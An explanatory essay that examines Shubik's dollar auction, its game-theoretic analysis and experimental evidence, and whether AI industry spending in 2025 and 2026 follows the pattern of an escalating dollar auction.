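# Shubik's dollar auction as a model of the AI race

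## What is the dollar auction, and how did it become a picture of the AI race?

The dollar auction is a game in which people bid for a dollar bill. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, published it in 1971. Players often bid well past a dollar, and people who study conflict have used the game ever since as a model of escalation. Writers on artificial intelligence have used it to describe the race among companies, and among states, to build the most capable AI systems. They worry that the contestants may spend more money or take more risk than winning could be worth.

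### How the bidding runs away

An auctioneer offers a dollar and takes bids in five-cent steps until nobody will bid higher. The highest bidder pays his bid and gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay his last bid and gets nothing. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) gives an example in which bidding ends with one person at 10 cents and another at 25. The higher bidder gets the dollar for 25 cents, and the other loses 10 cents.

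Suppose Ann opens at 5 cents, hoping to make 95. Ben thinks a dollar for 10 cents is still a bargain, so he bids 10. Ben is now the frontrunner, and Ann is the follower, the second-highest bidder. If she stops, she loses 5 cents. If she bids 15 and Ben stops, she makes 85, so she bids 15.

They continue like this until Ann has bid 45 cents and Ben 50. Ann's next bid, 55 cents, will bring the two bids to a total of $1.05, so from then on the auctioneer profits whoever wins. That doesn't matter to Ann. She will certainly lose 45 cents if she stops, but could gain 45 by winning at 55, so she raises.

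Eventually Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben has bid a dollar. Neither can make a profit any more, and the best Ben can do is break even. But Ann would lose 95 cents if she stopped now and only 5 cents if she won with a bid of $1.05, so she raises again. Now Ben would lose a whole dollar if he stopped, and a bid of $1.10 could cut that loss to 10 cents.

| Follower's last bid | Frontrunner's bid | Follower stops | Follower's next bid | Follower raises and rival stops |
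|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | loses $0.05 | $0.15 | gains $0.85 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | loses $0.45 | $0.55 | gains $0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | loses $0.95 | $1.05 | loses $0.05 |
| $1.00 | $1.05 | loses $1.00 | $1.10 | loses $0.10 |
| $4.95 | $5.00 | loses $4.95 | $5.05 | loses $4.05 |

In every row, a successful raise leaves the follower 90 cents better off than stopping, while a failed raise leaves her 10 cents worse off if she then gives up. These amounts are the same whether the bidding is at five cents or five dollars, because the follower's last bid is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later choice can recover. Ann must pay her 95 cents whether she stops or raises, so she is only deciding whether to risk another 10 cents for a chance at the dollar.

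Ann can find a reason to raise even if she completely ignores her past bids, as economists say she should. So the game isn't quite a case of throwing good money after bad, though people often describe it that way. Her reasoning overlooks the fact that Ben is making the same calculation.

### Shubik's three pages

Shubik's paper is three pages long, and much of its advice is about running a good party game. He recommends a large crowd and a moment "when spirits are high", because the trick depends on people not starting to calculate until at least two bids are in. The second bid matters most because a lone bidder can win a dollar for a nickel, but with two bidders, one always stands to lose money. Shubik reports that an auctioneer can then sell a dollar for considerably more than a dollar, and that total payments of three to five dollars are "not uncommon". Those totals include both bidders'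 payments, so the winning bid would be roughly $1.50 to $2.50. His evidence is experience of the game in social settings, which is much weaker than a controlled experiment.

Shubik called the game a paradigm for escalation, but he thought it applied to international conflict "only in a limited manner", since governments can signal to one another and partly commit themselves in ways that people at a party cannot. He also didn't think game theory offered a neat solution, and wrote that the formal model alone "does not appear to be adequate".

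The central idea of game theory is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only his own. In one equilibrium of the dollar auction, Ben is certain to top every bid, so Ann does best to stay out, and if she stays out, Ben has no reason to change. In another, their roles are reversed. Two strangers can't tell from the rules which of these equilibria they are in, and if each believes the other is about to give way, both keep bidding.

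Theorists often solve such problems by backward induction, working from a game's last possible move back to its first. The dollar auction as Shubik described it has no last possible move, because whoever has just been outbid can always bid again. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, created one by putting a known limit on the players' money, and concluded that rational players would not bid against each other at all. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, used the original rules and found, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, that no equilibrium brings in more on average than the prize is worth.

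### Some relatives of the game

The dollar auction is a kind of all-pay auction, the economists' term for an auction in which the losers, as well as the winner, pay their bids. Under Shubik's rule the runner-up is the only loser who pays, but in other versions every loser does. The choice of rule doesn't matter with two bidders, but it can with three, because under Shubik's rule a runner-up who drops to third place owes nothing and so has some reason to hope that a newcomer will join the bidding.

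Another close relative is the war of attrition, a contest in which each side keeps losing something for as long as it stays in, and the last to quit wins. An example is two shops that both lose money in a town with room for only one. The dollar auction is much the same contest played in turns. Two bidders who raise each other by a nickel are both paying to stay in a little longer.

The prisoner's dilemma is less like the dollar auction than people tend to assume. In that game the police question two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing gives a suspect the shorter sentence whatever the other does, so he doesn't need to guess what his partner will do. Both therefore confess and serve five years, when they could have served one.

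A bidder in the dollar auction has to guess what the other will do. Ann should raise if Ben is about to give up, but stop at once if he never will. O'Neill concludes that the auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the people who overbid. This difference matters when the game is used as an analogy, because two clear-headed prisoners still end up badly, while it is far from obvious that two clear-headed bidders would.

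### From party game to arms race

The first serious use of the game was to model the Cold War. Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, treated the auction as an example of a social trap, a situation in which people act against their own interest by making decisions that seem rational to them. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to the last two bidders. Their bids were weapons, and the prize was military security and political and economic domination of the world.

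Costanza wrote down the rule that a follower seems to obey. She raises if she thinks her chance of winning with the next bid is greater than

(next bid − her own last bid) ÷ value of the prize.

For Ann, who has bid 95 cents and is considering $1.05, that is 10 cents divided by a dollar, so she needs only a 10 per cent chance that Ben will quit. The rule also explains why bidders often switch to smaller steps when they grow unsure of themselves, since they need less confidence to justify a smaller step. Ann still has to estimate the probability herself, and she will get it wrong if she assumes that Ben is more sensible than she is.

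Costanza conceded that the dollar auction was "far from perfect" as a model of the arms race. Bidders in the auction know exactly what a dollar is worth, so they can tell when they have bid too much, but nobody could say exactly what the superpowers were competing for, let alone put a value on it. Even the cost of the bids was uncertain once it included the chance of a nuclear exchange. Costanza argued that this uncertainty makes matters worse, because people who misjudge costs and benefits are easier to trap. He may be right, but the same uncertainty undercuts his claim that the cost of the bidding was "now no doubt well above the value of the prize". He gives no figure for either the cost or the prize.

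He also tried to show that governments reason enough like bidders for the comparison to hold, relying on the work of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. Bueno de Mesquita's study of 162 years of threats, interventions and wars found that leaders start serious disputes only when they expect to gain by them, though they are sometimes wrong. In 1856 Prussia entered a dispute with Switzerland over Neuchâtel, then backed down after discovering that it had underestimated French and British support for the Swiss. This is decent evidence of limited foresight but weaker evidence of a dollar auction, because Prussia was able to stop and a trapped bidder supposedly is not.

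Costanza proposed a tax on weapons as a way out, and the auction shows how it would work. If each bid is taxed at a little over 86 per cent, Ann's $1.05 bid costs her slightly more than $1.95. Even if she is certain to win the dollar, she ends up about 95 cents down, the same as if she stopped, so she has no reason to raise. Costanza tried this in classrooms and found that it stopped the bidding at any level. The auctioneer can collect the tax in a classroom, but no one could collect it from the two superpowers. Costanza suggested that non-nuclear countries might form a cartel and threaten a trade boycott, but he acknowledged that this idea was preliminary.

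### Alexander and Moloch

Many readers interested in AI will have learned of the game from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote about it twice. Neither text contains the argument they might expect.

Alexander (2012), in *Game Theory As A Dark Art*, presents the dollar auction as a story about a professor with $20 and an expensive lunch to pay for. The professor auctions the $20 to students under the rule that everyone pays their bid. Alice has bid $18 and Bob $19. Alice bids $20, expecting that Bob won't pay more than $20 for $20. Bob bids $21, because losing $1 is better than losing $19. Alice then bids $22. Alexander says that in theory only the players' funds limit the bidding, and he cites Max Bazerman, who has run many such auctions and reports once taking $407 for a $20 bill. Alexander concludes that someone who controls the rules can manipulate people, one sensible-looking step at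 a time, into paying for his lunch. The passage doesn't mention arms races or AI.

The auction also appears in a much more famous essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). The essay collects fourteen examples of what Alexander calls multipolar traps, situations in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. He personifies the pattern as Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, drawing on a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The dollar auction is the second example and gets only a few sentences. Alexander writes that with odd enough rules, you can exploit poor coordination to make someone pay $10 for a dollar bill. An onlooker can see that nobody should do this, but from inside "each individual step taken might be rational". He presents this only as a possibility and does not argue for it further.

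Alexander lists arms races separately, as his eighth example, and explains them differently. Countries spend heavily on defence because any country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spent more. This pressure doesn't depend on money already lost, since a country that had never spent anything on its military would face it too.

Alexander discusses AI later in the essay, again without mentioning the auction. He argues that new technology will weaken the things that now keep these traps in check, such as spare resources and physical limits. He fears that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, will remake the world to serve some arbitrary goal. He hopes instead for one that shares human values and is powerful enough to end destructive competition. He says that several competitors reaching that point at once would be disastrous, but he never describes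 them as bidders who cannot stop.

It is doubtful whether the auction belongs on Alexander's list. He says the examples all involve competitors who "throw some other value under the bus" to get ahead, until everyone has made the same sacrifice and nobody is ahead any more. That fits a factory owner who cuts wages because his rivals have, but it is hard to say what value Ann and Ben are sacrificing, apart from their money. Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, complains more generally that no single principle covers all fourteen examples. He thinks the core of the essay is about evolution in populations where ruthless competitors multiply and scrupulous ones die out, which is not much like two people stuck in an auction.

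### Why dollar auctions are rare

Other critics accept that the trap is real in principle but ask why it is so rarely seen. The blogger José Luis Ricón, who went through Alexander's examples one by one, thinks the dollar auction is easy to defeat. Someone in the room need only explain what the rules lead to. Failing that, a bidder can bid one cent, announce that he will top any rival bid, and sign an enforceable contract to do so. The others back off, and he wins the dollar for one cent.

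The first remedy works best before anyone has bid. Once Ann and Ben have bid, an explanation doesn't get their money back, and understanding the game seems to protect bidders less than Ricón supposes. Costanza quotes the psychologist Allan Teger's report that experts on game theory were among the people who bid more than a dollar at university departments. The second remedy is sound, but it works only if someone enforces the contract and only one bidder thinks of it. If both bind themselves never to stop, they are worse off than if neither had.

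Mowshowitz (2019) argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that if Alexander's traps were as strong as he makes them sound, the world should be full of them, and it isn't. He points out that "Dollar auctions are not all over the internet." Alexander himself had noted in *Game Theory As A Dark Art* that Swoopo, an auction site that seemed to have built a business on the idea, had gone bankrupt. Mowshowitz also says that most military budgets seem to him to stay at a reasonable share of the economy.

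This is a good reply to the claim that competition must always end in ruin. It is weaker against the claim that one particular contest might, since a trap can be rare because people avoid it when they can, and some contests are harder to avoid than a party game. Mowshowitz also makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do. He writes that the ordinary ways people hold off disaster will not be enough against it.

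The comparison between the auction and the AI race joins two things that Alexander treated separately, and people who make it may mean either of two claims. The spending argument is that AI developers keep investing even after their spending exceeds what winning is worth, because stopping would forfeit what they have already spent. The risk argument is that rival developers keep accepting a little more risk of disaster to finish first.

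## Do rational bidders pay more than a dollar?

Whether rational bidders ever pay more than a dollar depends largely on whether their money can run out. If both have limited money and know the exact limits, theory predicts a single bid. If their money is unlimited, they may pay more than a dollar without making a mistake, though on average they won't.

### When the money can run out

O'Neill assumed that two players have equal budgets and know it, bid in nickels, and can't collude or make threats. He also assumed that a player doesn't bid when bidding and not bidding would pay the same. If each has $2.50, the first player should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid.

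The figure comes from working backwards. Nobody can top $2.50, so whoever bids it wins. Suppose Ann has already bid $1.55. If Ben tops her, she can jump to $2.50, paying another 95 cents to get a dollar. From $1.50 the jump would cost her a full dollar, so she wouldn't make it. Ben can work out that Ann will beat anything he bids below $2.50, and that jumping to $2.50 himself would cost him at least another dollar. He therefore quits, so a bid of $1.55 wins just as a bid of $2.50 would.

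The same reasoning applies one stage earlier. A player at 60 cents would pay 95 cents more to reach $1.55. So if Ann opens at 60 cents and Ben makes a modest raise, she jumps to $1.55 and wins. Ben could bid $1.55 before she does, but that would cost him $1.55, so he stays out and Ann makes 40 cents. If she had opened at 55 cents, Ben could have bid 60 and taken her place.

Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, give O'Neill's general formula. With a budget of b and a prize of s, both counted in bidding units, the opening bid is

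(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. A budget of $2.50 is 50 nickels and a dollar is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12 nickels, or 60 cents.

The formula is very sensitive to the budget. If both players have $2.85, the opening bid is 95 cents. If each has one more nickel, it falls to 5 cents. People at a party don't know each other's budgets that precisely, so the theorem is a poor guide for them. But it does support his view that the game is not inherently a trap.

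Later theorists changed O'Neill's assumptions and found that rational bidders could escalate. Wolfgang Leininger (1989) allowed mixed strategies, in which a player leaves the choice between bidding and stopping partly to chance, and found equilibria with escalation. He also considered a version with no minimum raise, where the players can keep outbidding each other by smaller and smaller amounts as the price approaches a limit. Gabrielle Demange (1992) made the players unsure of each other's strength and found that the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

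Mixing makes sense only for a player who is indifferent between bidding and stopping, and under O'Neill's rule for ties, such a player stops. In *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006) avoided exact ties by assuming that the prize is never worth a whole number of bidding units. They found that players with a known budget limit then never mix, and that there is never more than one bid. This suggests that escalation under a known limit depends on how people behave when they are exactly indifferent.

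Dekel and colleagues also studied jump bids, which are raises larger than the minimum. Suppose there is no budget limit and Ann values the prize at least a nickel more than Ben does. If they can raise only by the minimum, Ben may still win, and in one equilibrium he is certain to. If they can bid any amount, Ann always wins and pays almost nothing. Ben knows she could bid so much that catching up would cost him more than the prize is worth to him, so she never has to. When both value the prize equally, the possibility of a large bid does not determine the outcome.

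A budget limit changes the winner again. If raises are fixed and at least one budget is finite, the player with more money wins almost for free, even if the prize is worth less to him, because his rival can see that he would run out of money first and gives up at the start.

### When the bidding can go on for ever

In their 2017 draft, Ødegaard and Zheng kept Shubik's unlimited budgets and fixed raises but made every bidder pay. They looked for subgame perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy at any point the game could reach, even if play never gets there.

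Take Ann at 45 cents and Ben at 50. Ann has to pass Ben's bid, not just match it, so raising costs her two increments, or 10 cents. If Ben then quits, she gets a dollar. If he raises, she is the follower again, and in this equilibrium a follower can expect nothing from the rest of the game. Her raise therefore breaks even if Ben quits with probability 0.1. The same goes for Ben when he is behind, so each follower continues with probability

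1 − 2(0.05)/1 = 0.9.

Ann's 45 cents is a sunk cost and doesn't appear in the calculation, so the answer would be the same if she had bid $4.95.

Wikipedia's article *Dollar auction* gives the probability of quitting as 5 per cent, but under Shubik's rules it should be 10 per cent. The 5 per cent figure would be correct if a raise cost only one nickel, as in the version that Dekel and colleagues analysed, where one of the two players can take the lead by matching the other's bid.

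In the two-player equilibrium with the most escalation, one player opens at 5 cents and the other bids against him with probability 0.95. The opener pays 5 cents for a 5 per cent chance of getting the dollar unopposed, so he breaks even on average too. Together the bidders pay an average of exactly $1, the full value of the prize, which economists call full dissipation.

Individual games can cost much more or much less than the average. For the top bid to pass a dollar, the second player must enter and the two players must then make 19 more raises between them. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.9^19, or about 13 per cent. Their combined payments pass a dollar much sooner, when the top bid reaches 55 cents, which has a chance of 0.95 × 0.9^9, or about 37 per cent. So rational bidders sometimes pay more than a dollar for a dollar, but games that end at lower bids offset this. Totals of three dollars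 or more, which Shubik called "not uncommon", should occur in only about 4 or 5 per cent of games.

The same rules also allow an equilibrium in which the second player stays out and the opener gets the dollar for a nickel. The second player stays out because he expects the contest that would follow his entry to be worth nothing to him. Between these two cases there is an equilibrium for every probability of entry from zero to 0.95.

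### Three bidders

In the equilibria above, anyone who falls into third place gives up permanently. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, describe other equilibria in which the third bidder keeps trying to retake the lead. When he is almost too far behind for another attempt to be worthwhile, the second bidder stops raising and lets him try unopposed. If he does, all three continue bidding; otherwise, the auction ends.

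The second bidder is acting out of self-interest, because if the third drops out, the other two are left in the fight described above, in which the follower can expect to gain nothing. In the model with a dollar prize and nickel raises, when the three bids stand a nickel apart, the leader can expect to gain 20 cents from then on, the second bidder about 39 cents and the third 2.5 cents. In the two-way fight, the leader can expect 10 cents and the others nothing.

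Second place is worth more than first in this equilibrium because the second bidder can raise next and may then be leading when the third gives up. The equilibrium requires a prize worth more than 17.5 increments, so a dollar auctioned in nickels, at 20 increments, only just qualifies. A third bidder can therefore make the contest less wasteful, but only if all three understand this delicate pattern and expect the others to follow it.

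### Is endless bidding rational?

Lescanne and Perrinel (2018), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, argue that escalation is rational in a game with no end. They prove that never bidding is not an equilibrium, since if Ben will never bid, Ann can take the dollar for a nickel. They first believed that it was an equilibrium, but changed their minds after failing to prove it in Coq, a program that checks proofs. They find two equilibria, in each of which one player always continues and the other always stops.

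Their case for escalation combines the two. At any point Ann may assume that Ben will stop bidding from then on, which makes it rational for her to continue. Ben may assume the same about Ann. If both keep assuming this, the bidding never ends, although each is following a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

The two equilibria are sound, and Dekel and colleagues find them as well. In each, one bidder is willing to keep raising and the other quits as soon as it is their turn. But Ann and Ben are following strategies from different equilibria, so both keep raising, and each wrongly expects the other to quit. Ann's first raise may be reasonable. By her twentieth, Ben has raised nineteen times when she expected him to quit, and the argument gives her no reason to keep expecting it. It shows that continuing can be the best reply to a belief, but not that a sensible person would keep that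 belief.

In *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, Lescanne (2011) objects to cutting an infinite game short with a budget limit and then assuming that the answer also holds without the limit. He is right, since removing the limit replaces O'Neill's single solution with a range of solutions. He also says his opponents conclude that neither player should start, but in O'Neill's solution the first player opens at 60 cents.

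The 0.9 equilibrium is a stronger argument for rational escalation because neither player has to be wrong about the other. But its average payment never exceeds the prize, which limits what rationality can explain.

### What people do

Real bidders sometimes bid far more than anyone does in these models. Murnighan (2002), in *A Very Extreme Case of the Dollar Auction*, describes auctioning a $20 bill to a class of executive MBA students. Ku (2000), in *Auctions and Auction Fever*, retells the story. Bidding started at $1 and rose in dollar steps until two people were left at $18. One bid $19 and the other $20. The first hesitated, then bid $21. Murnighan gradually increased the steps, which had reached $50 by the time the bidding got to $1,200. The bidding stopped with one student at $2,000 and the other at $1,950.

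No belief about the other bidder could justify the last raise financially. With $50 steps, the winner's previous bid would have been $1,900, so the final bid cost another $100 for a chance at $20. Even if the raise had been certain to win, stopping would have saved $80. The winner explained that "my ego took over and my competitive juices began to flow."

Murnighan published the story of this one class because it was so extreme. In another of his classes, with about seventy people, the winner paid $54 for a $20 bill. If bids rise a dollar at a time, the equilibrium with the most escalation would produce a bid that high in roughly one game in 250. But instructors remember and retell their most dramatic auctions, so neither case is strong evidence of how often people overbid.

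Laboratory experiments give a better idea of ordinary behaviour. Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016), in *The Dollar Auction Game: A laboratory comparison between Individuals and Groups*, recruited 48 people in Bari. Sixteen played alone and 32 in teams of two, so each condition had eight pairs of opponents. They bid for a prize worth one euro, played ten rounds against the same opponent, and were paid for one round chosen at random. A 30-second clock restarted after each bid.

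The researchers tested the prediction that the winner bids the minimum, worth one euro cent, and the loser bids nothing. Actual bids were significantly higher. Teams came closer to the prediction than individuals did, but in the version published in 2019 the researchers report that individuals were nearly as close by the final rounds.

This is good evidence against the one-bid equilibrium but much weaker evidence that people are irrational, because losers also bid in Ødegaard and Zheng's other equilibria. The statistics are also less reliable than they look, because the 80 observations in each test come from only eight pairs playing ten times each, and what a pair does in one round surely affects the next.

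The largest body of data comes from penny auctions, in which people pay a fee for each bid. Ødegaard and Zheng give the example of paying 75 cents to raise the price by one cent. The last bidder wins but must also pay the final price. Ned Augenblick studied two datasets covering 166,000 auctions in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (2016). In theory, unless an auction ends immediately, bidders should bid just often enough that each bid breaks even on average, but Augenblick calculated that the auctioneers' average profit margins were above 50 per cent. Overbidding on this scale is hard to attribute to a few excitable students, although the incentives differ from those in a dollar auction because the fees don't count towards the price.

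### Sunk costs, spite or crossed signals

The usual explanation, given by Allan Teger (1980), is that people feel they have too much invested to quit. Many subjects in Bari said they kept bidding to minimise their losses. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because a follower who pays 10 cents for a fair chance at a dollar could truthfully say the same.

A better test is whether people become less willing to quit as their past spending grows. In the 0.9 equilibrium, the chance of quitting is the same at every price. The best evidence for the sunk-cost explanation comes from Augenblick, who added a sunk-cost fallacy to the theory of penny auctions, used it to predict when bidding would stop, and found that the data matched his predictions. He also found that players learn to correct the mistake, but slowly.

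The cost of losing can't fully explain overbidding, because people also get carried away when losing would cost them nothing. Ku describes a study by Deepak Malhotra and Murnighan of auctions in Chicago in 1999 that sold 140 fibreglass cows for charity. At the live auction, the auctioneers' estimates averaged $4,081 and the prices averaged $32,300. Losing bidders owed nothing, yet people were more likely to break their own limits near the end, when only a few rivals remained. Malhotra and Murnighan found considerable support for rivalry and time pressure as causes of the bidding, and only some for commitment to past effort. Generosity may account for part of the prices, since the money went to charity, but it doesn't obviously explain why people were more likely to break their limits near the end.

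Spite is another possibility. Waniek and colleagues gave each player a spite coefficient α and supposed that he tries to maximise

(1 − α) × his own profit − α × his rival's profit.

A bidder with α = 0 cares only about his own money, and one with α = 1 cares only about hurting his rival. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $2.50, Ann follows O'Neill's strategy, and she doesn't suspect that Ben's α is 1. She opens at 60 cents and he bids 65. She raises her bid to $1.55, expecting him to quit, but he bids $2.50. Ann loses $1.55 and Ben loses $1.50, which he considers worth it because she lost money too.

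*The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that each player knows how spiteful the other is. If both have an α of at least one half, they still bid against each other, and with budgets of $2.50 each, their final bids are $2.50 and $1.50. If both are below one half, the auction usually ends after one bid. So the theory depends on bidders who care at least as much about making a rival lose a dollar as about gaining one themselves. Some people may, but neither paper measures spite in real bidders. Murnighan's students talked about winning and not giving up, which isn't quite the same as wanting the other person to suffer.

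Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that a bidding war may be only a failure of coordination, in which the players act on different equilibria. This explains why two sensible strangers might start one. It also fits the improvement in Bari, where the same opponents played each other ten times and could learn what to expect. But people who were simply correcting a mistake would improve too.

Coordination failure explains the penny auctions less well. If bidders judged correctly how likely their rivals were to quit, they would break even on average in any equilibrium. Augenblick found large and persistent losses, which means that bidders either keep overestimating their chances or are paying for something besides the prize.

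## Does AI spending follow the pattern of a dollar auction?

AI spending differs from a dollar auction in that second place is worth a good deal and nobody knows how much first place is worth. The two look similar because technology companies are putting far more money into AI than they currently earn from it.

Genestoux (2025), in *The Dollar Auction & Economic Bubbles*, calls the parallel between AI spending and the dollar auction "exact". He points to Microsoft's dominance in operating systems and Google's in search, which arose partly because a service with more users is more valuable to new users. He argues that companies now expect a single AI platform to capture most of the value and expect to lose everything if they don't compete, so each has a reason to invest billions. Genestoux then argues that once a company has invested, "stopping means losing everything you've put in so far",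 so it keeps going even if its chances are getting worse and the industry's total spending has passed what the market could be worth.

Another 2025 essay makes the comparison in its title, *The AGI race is an all-pay auction*. Taken literally, the title is a weaker claim than calling the race a dollar auction, because bidders in an all-pay auction needn't end up bidding more than the prize is worth.

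### A big prize and a big bill

The spending argument mixes a claim about the past with a claim about the future, which is that a huge prize justifies huge bids. A one-in-ten chance at a market worth $2 trillion is worth $200 billion on average, so a company might sensibly spend up to that much. This would be equally true of a company that had spent nothing on AI, so it doesn't depend on being trapped by earlier bids.

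The claim that money already spent compels a company to spend more is, as Genestoux words it, the sunk-cost fallacy. A better version is that past spending has bought data centres, staff and customers, so the next step costs an established company, like Ann, less than it would cost a newcomer. But this gives the company a reason to continue only if the next step is worth its own cost.

Genestoux also wrongly counts valuations as bids. He adds the companies' investments to their implied valuations, gets a total above $500 billion, and wonders whether the industry is bidding $20 for a dollar. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, its investors paid in only the $6.6 billion. The $157 billion was an estimate of what the company was worth, which is closer to the prize than to a bid.

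### What goes in and what comes out

Investment has since grown so large that the comparison can be made without the valuations. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending, the money companies spend on lasting assets such as buildings and computers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51 billion went to its cloud business, which rents out computing power.

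Revenue has grown quickly too. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. In late August, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the total at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

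The growth then slowed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September and returned to an operating loss. That revenue equals an annual rate of $68 billion, hardly more than the $65 billion rate the company had reportedly reached by the end of July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

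The $740 billion and the $100 billion are not directly comparable. The four large companies also earn money from AI in other ways, including better-targeted advertising, and they expect their data centres to earn revenue for years. Adding everyone's revenue together would also count some of it twice, because the laboratories pay cloud companies for computing. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports a fairer comparison by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings. They found that six large builders of data centres had spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they had earned from AI. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), a later article, compares several independent estimates. These suggest that companies need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify the investment, five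 or six times what they make now.

Falling prices make that harder to reach. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price businesses actually paid for tokens fell 41 per cent between March and early September.

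Cheaper tokens needn't reduce revenue if customers buy enough extra. Customers are certainly buying more, but their bills have nearly stopped growing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments by American businesses through Ramp, a corporate card company. These businesses' spending on AI reached a new peak in October but was only 1.65 per cent higher than in September, after two months with almost no growth. One per cent of the businesses supply 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group, so a few customers' decisions could change the figures a lot. Ramp's customers are also only part of the market.

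### More than one winner

A dollar auction has one winner, and Genestoux expects AI to have one too. The cloud business is a poor precedent for that, because three large providers are all growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue was $46 billion at Amazon (up 39 per cent over the year), about $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure (up 48 per cent) and about $31 billion at Google (up 103 per cent), according to 王 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

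The laboratories don't seem to be in a market with one winner either. Anthropic started well behind OpenAI and overtook it in revenue in 2026. OpenAI cut its prices by four-fifths in July, which it would have had much less reason to do without close rivals. It published a chart with the cut that compares models by quality and cost, and Woolf points out that without the cut Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, finds that competition from cheaper models is holding down what businesses spend.

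This is good evidence about the market in 2026, but it doesn't rule out a single winner later. The main reason to expect one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If the first laboratory to achieve this gained a lead that nobody could close, today's competition would be a poor guide to how the race ends. Some of the companies are planning for it. Mowshowitz describes it as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An executive at Google DeepMind called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" (Eisenhammer, 2026, *Analysis-AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out*).

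A financial crash could also leave fewer companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms might absorb their weaker rivals, as happened with the railways. The winner would then be whichever company still had money when the others ran out, not necessarily the highest bidder.

### A prize of unknown size

Ann and Ben know when the bidding has passed a dollar, but nobody can say when spending on AI will exceed what the prize is worth. Eisenhammer reports that Anthropic's economists modelled economic growth in 2030 at 2.4 per cent a year if AI has a modest effect, 5.4 per cent if it has a substantial one and 15.4 per cent in an extreme case. They gave no probabilities. The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited in the essay *AI Capex Arms Race*, expects AI to add no more than 1.6 per cent to GDP over a decade.

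Short-term forecasts have been wrong as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd notes that Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. His own forecast that the leading laboratories would reach $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high.

Unlike the dollar in Shubik's auction, the prize in the AI race can also grow as companies spend. A new data centre lets a company serve customers it would otherwise have turned away, and research makes the product better. Amazon's management expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, partly because of the capacity it is adding. Competition shrinks the prize, because price cuts reduce what any winner can charge. A company that raises its spending may therefore simply have raised its estimate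 of the prize, which a bidder for a dollar can never do.

### What the loser keeps

Unlike the second-highest bidder in Shubik's game, who wins nothing, OpenAI still earns substantial revenue in second place. In the year to August 2026 it lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic, yet its annualised revenue tripled, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. Revenue isn't profit, however, and OpenAI may not keep customers who can switch easily.

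A company that falls behind can also recover some of what it has spent. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) describes how the most advanced chips might move to less demanding jobs over time, first training new models, then running those models for customers who pay well, and finally doing cheap bulk work. An owner with no use for a data centre can rent it out. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026) discusses SpaceX's emerging business of renting out data centres. Companies can't recover what they spent on training runs or last year's salaries in this way.

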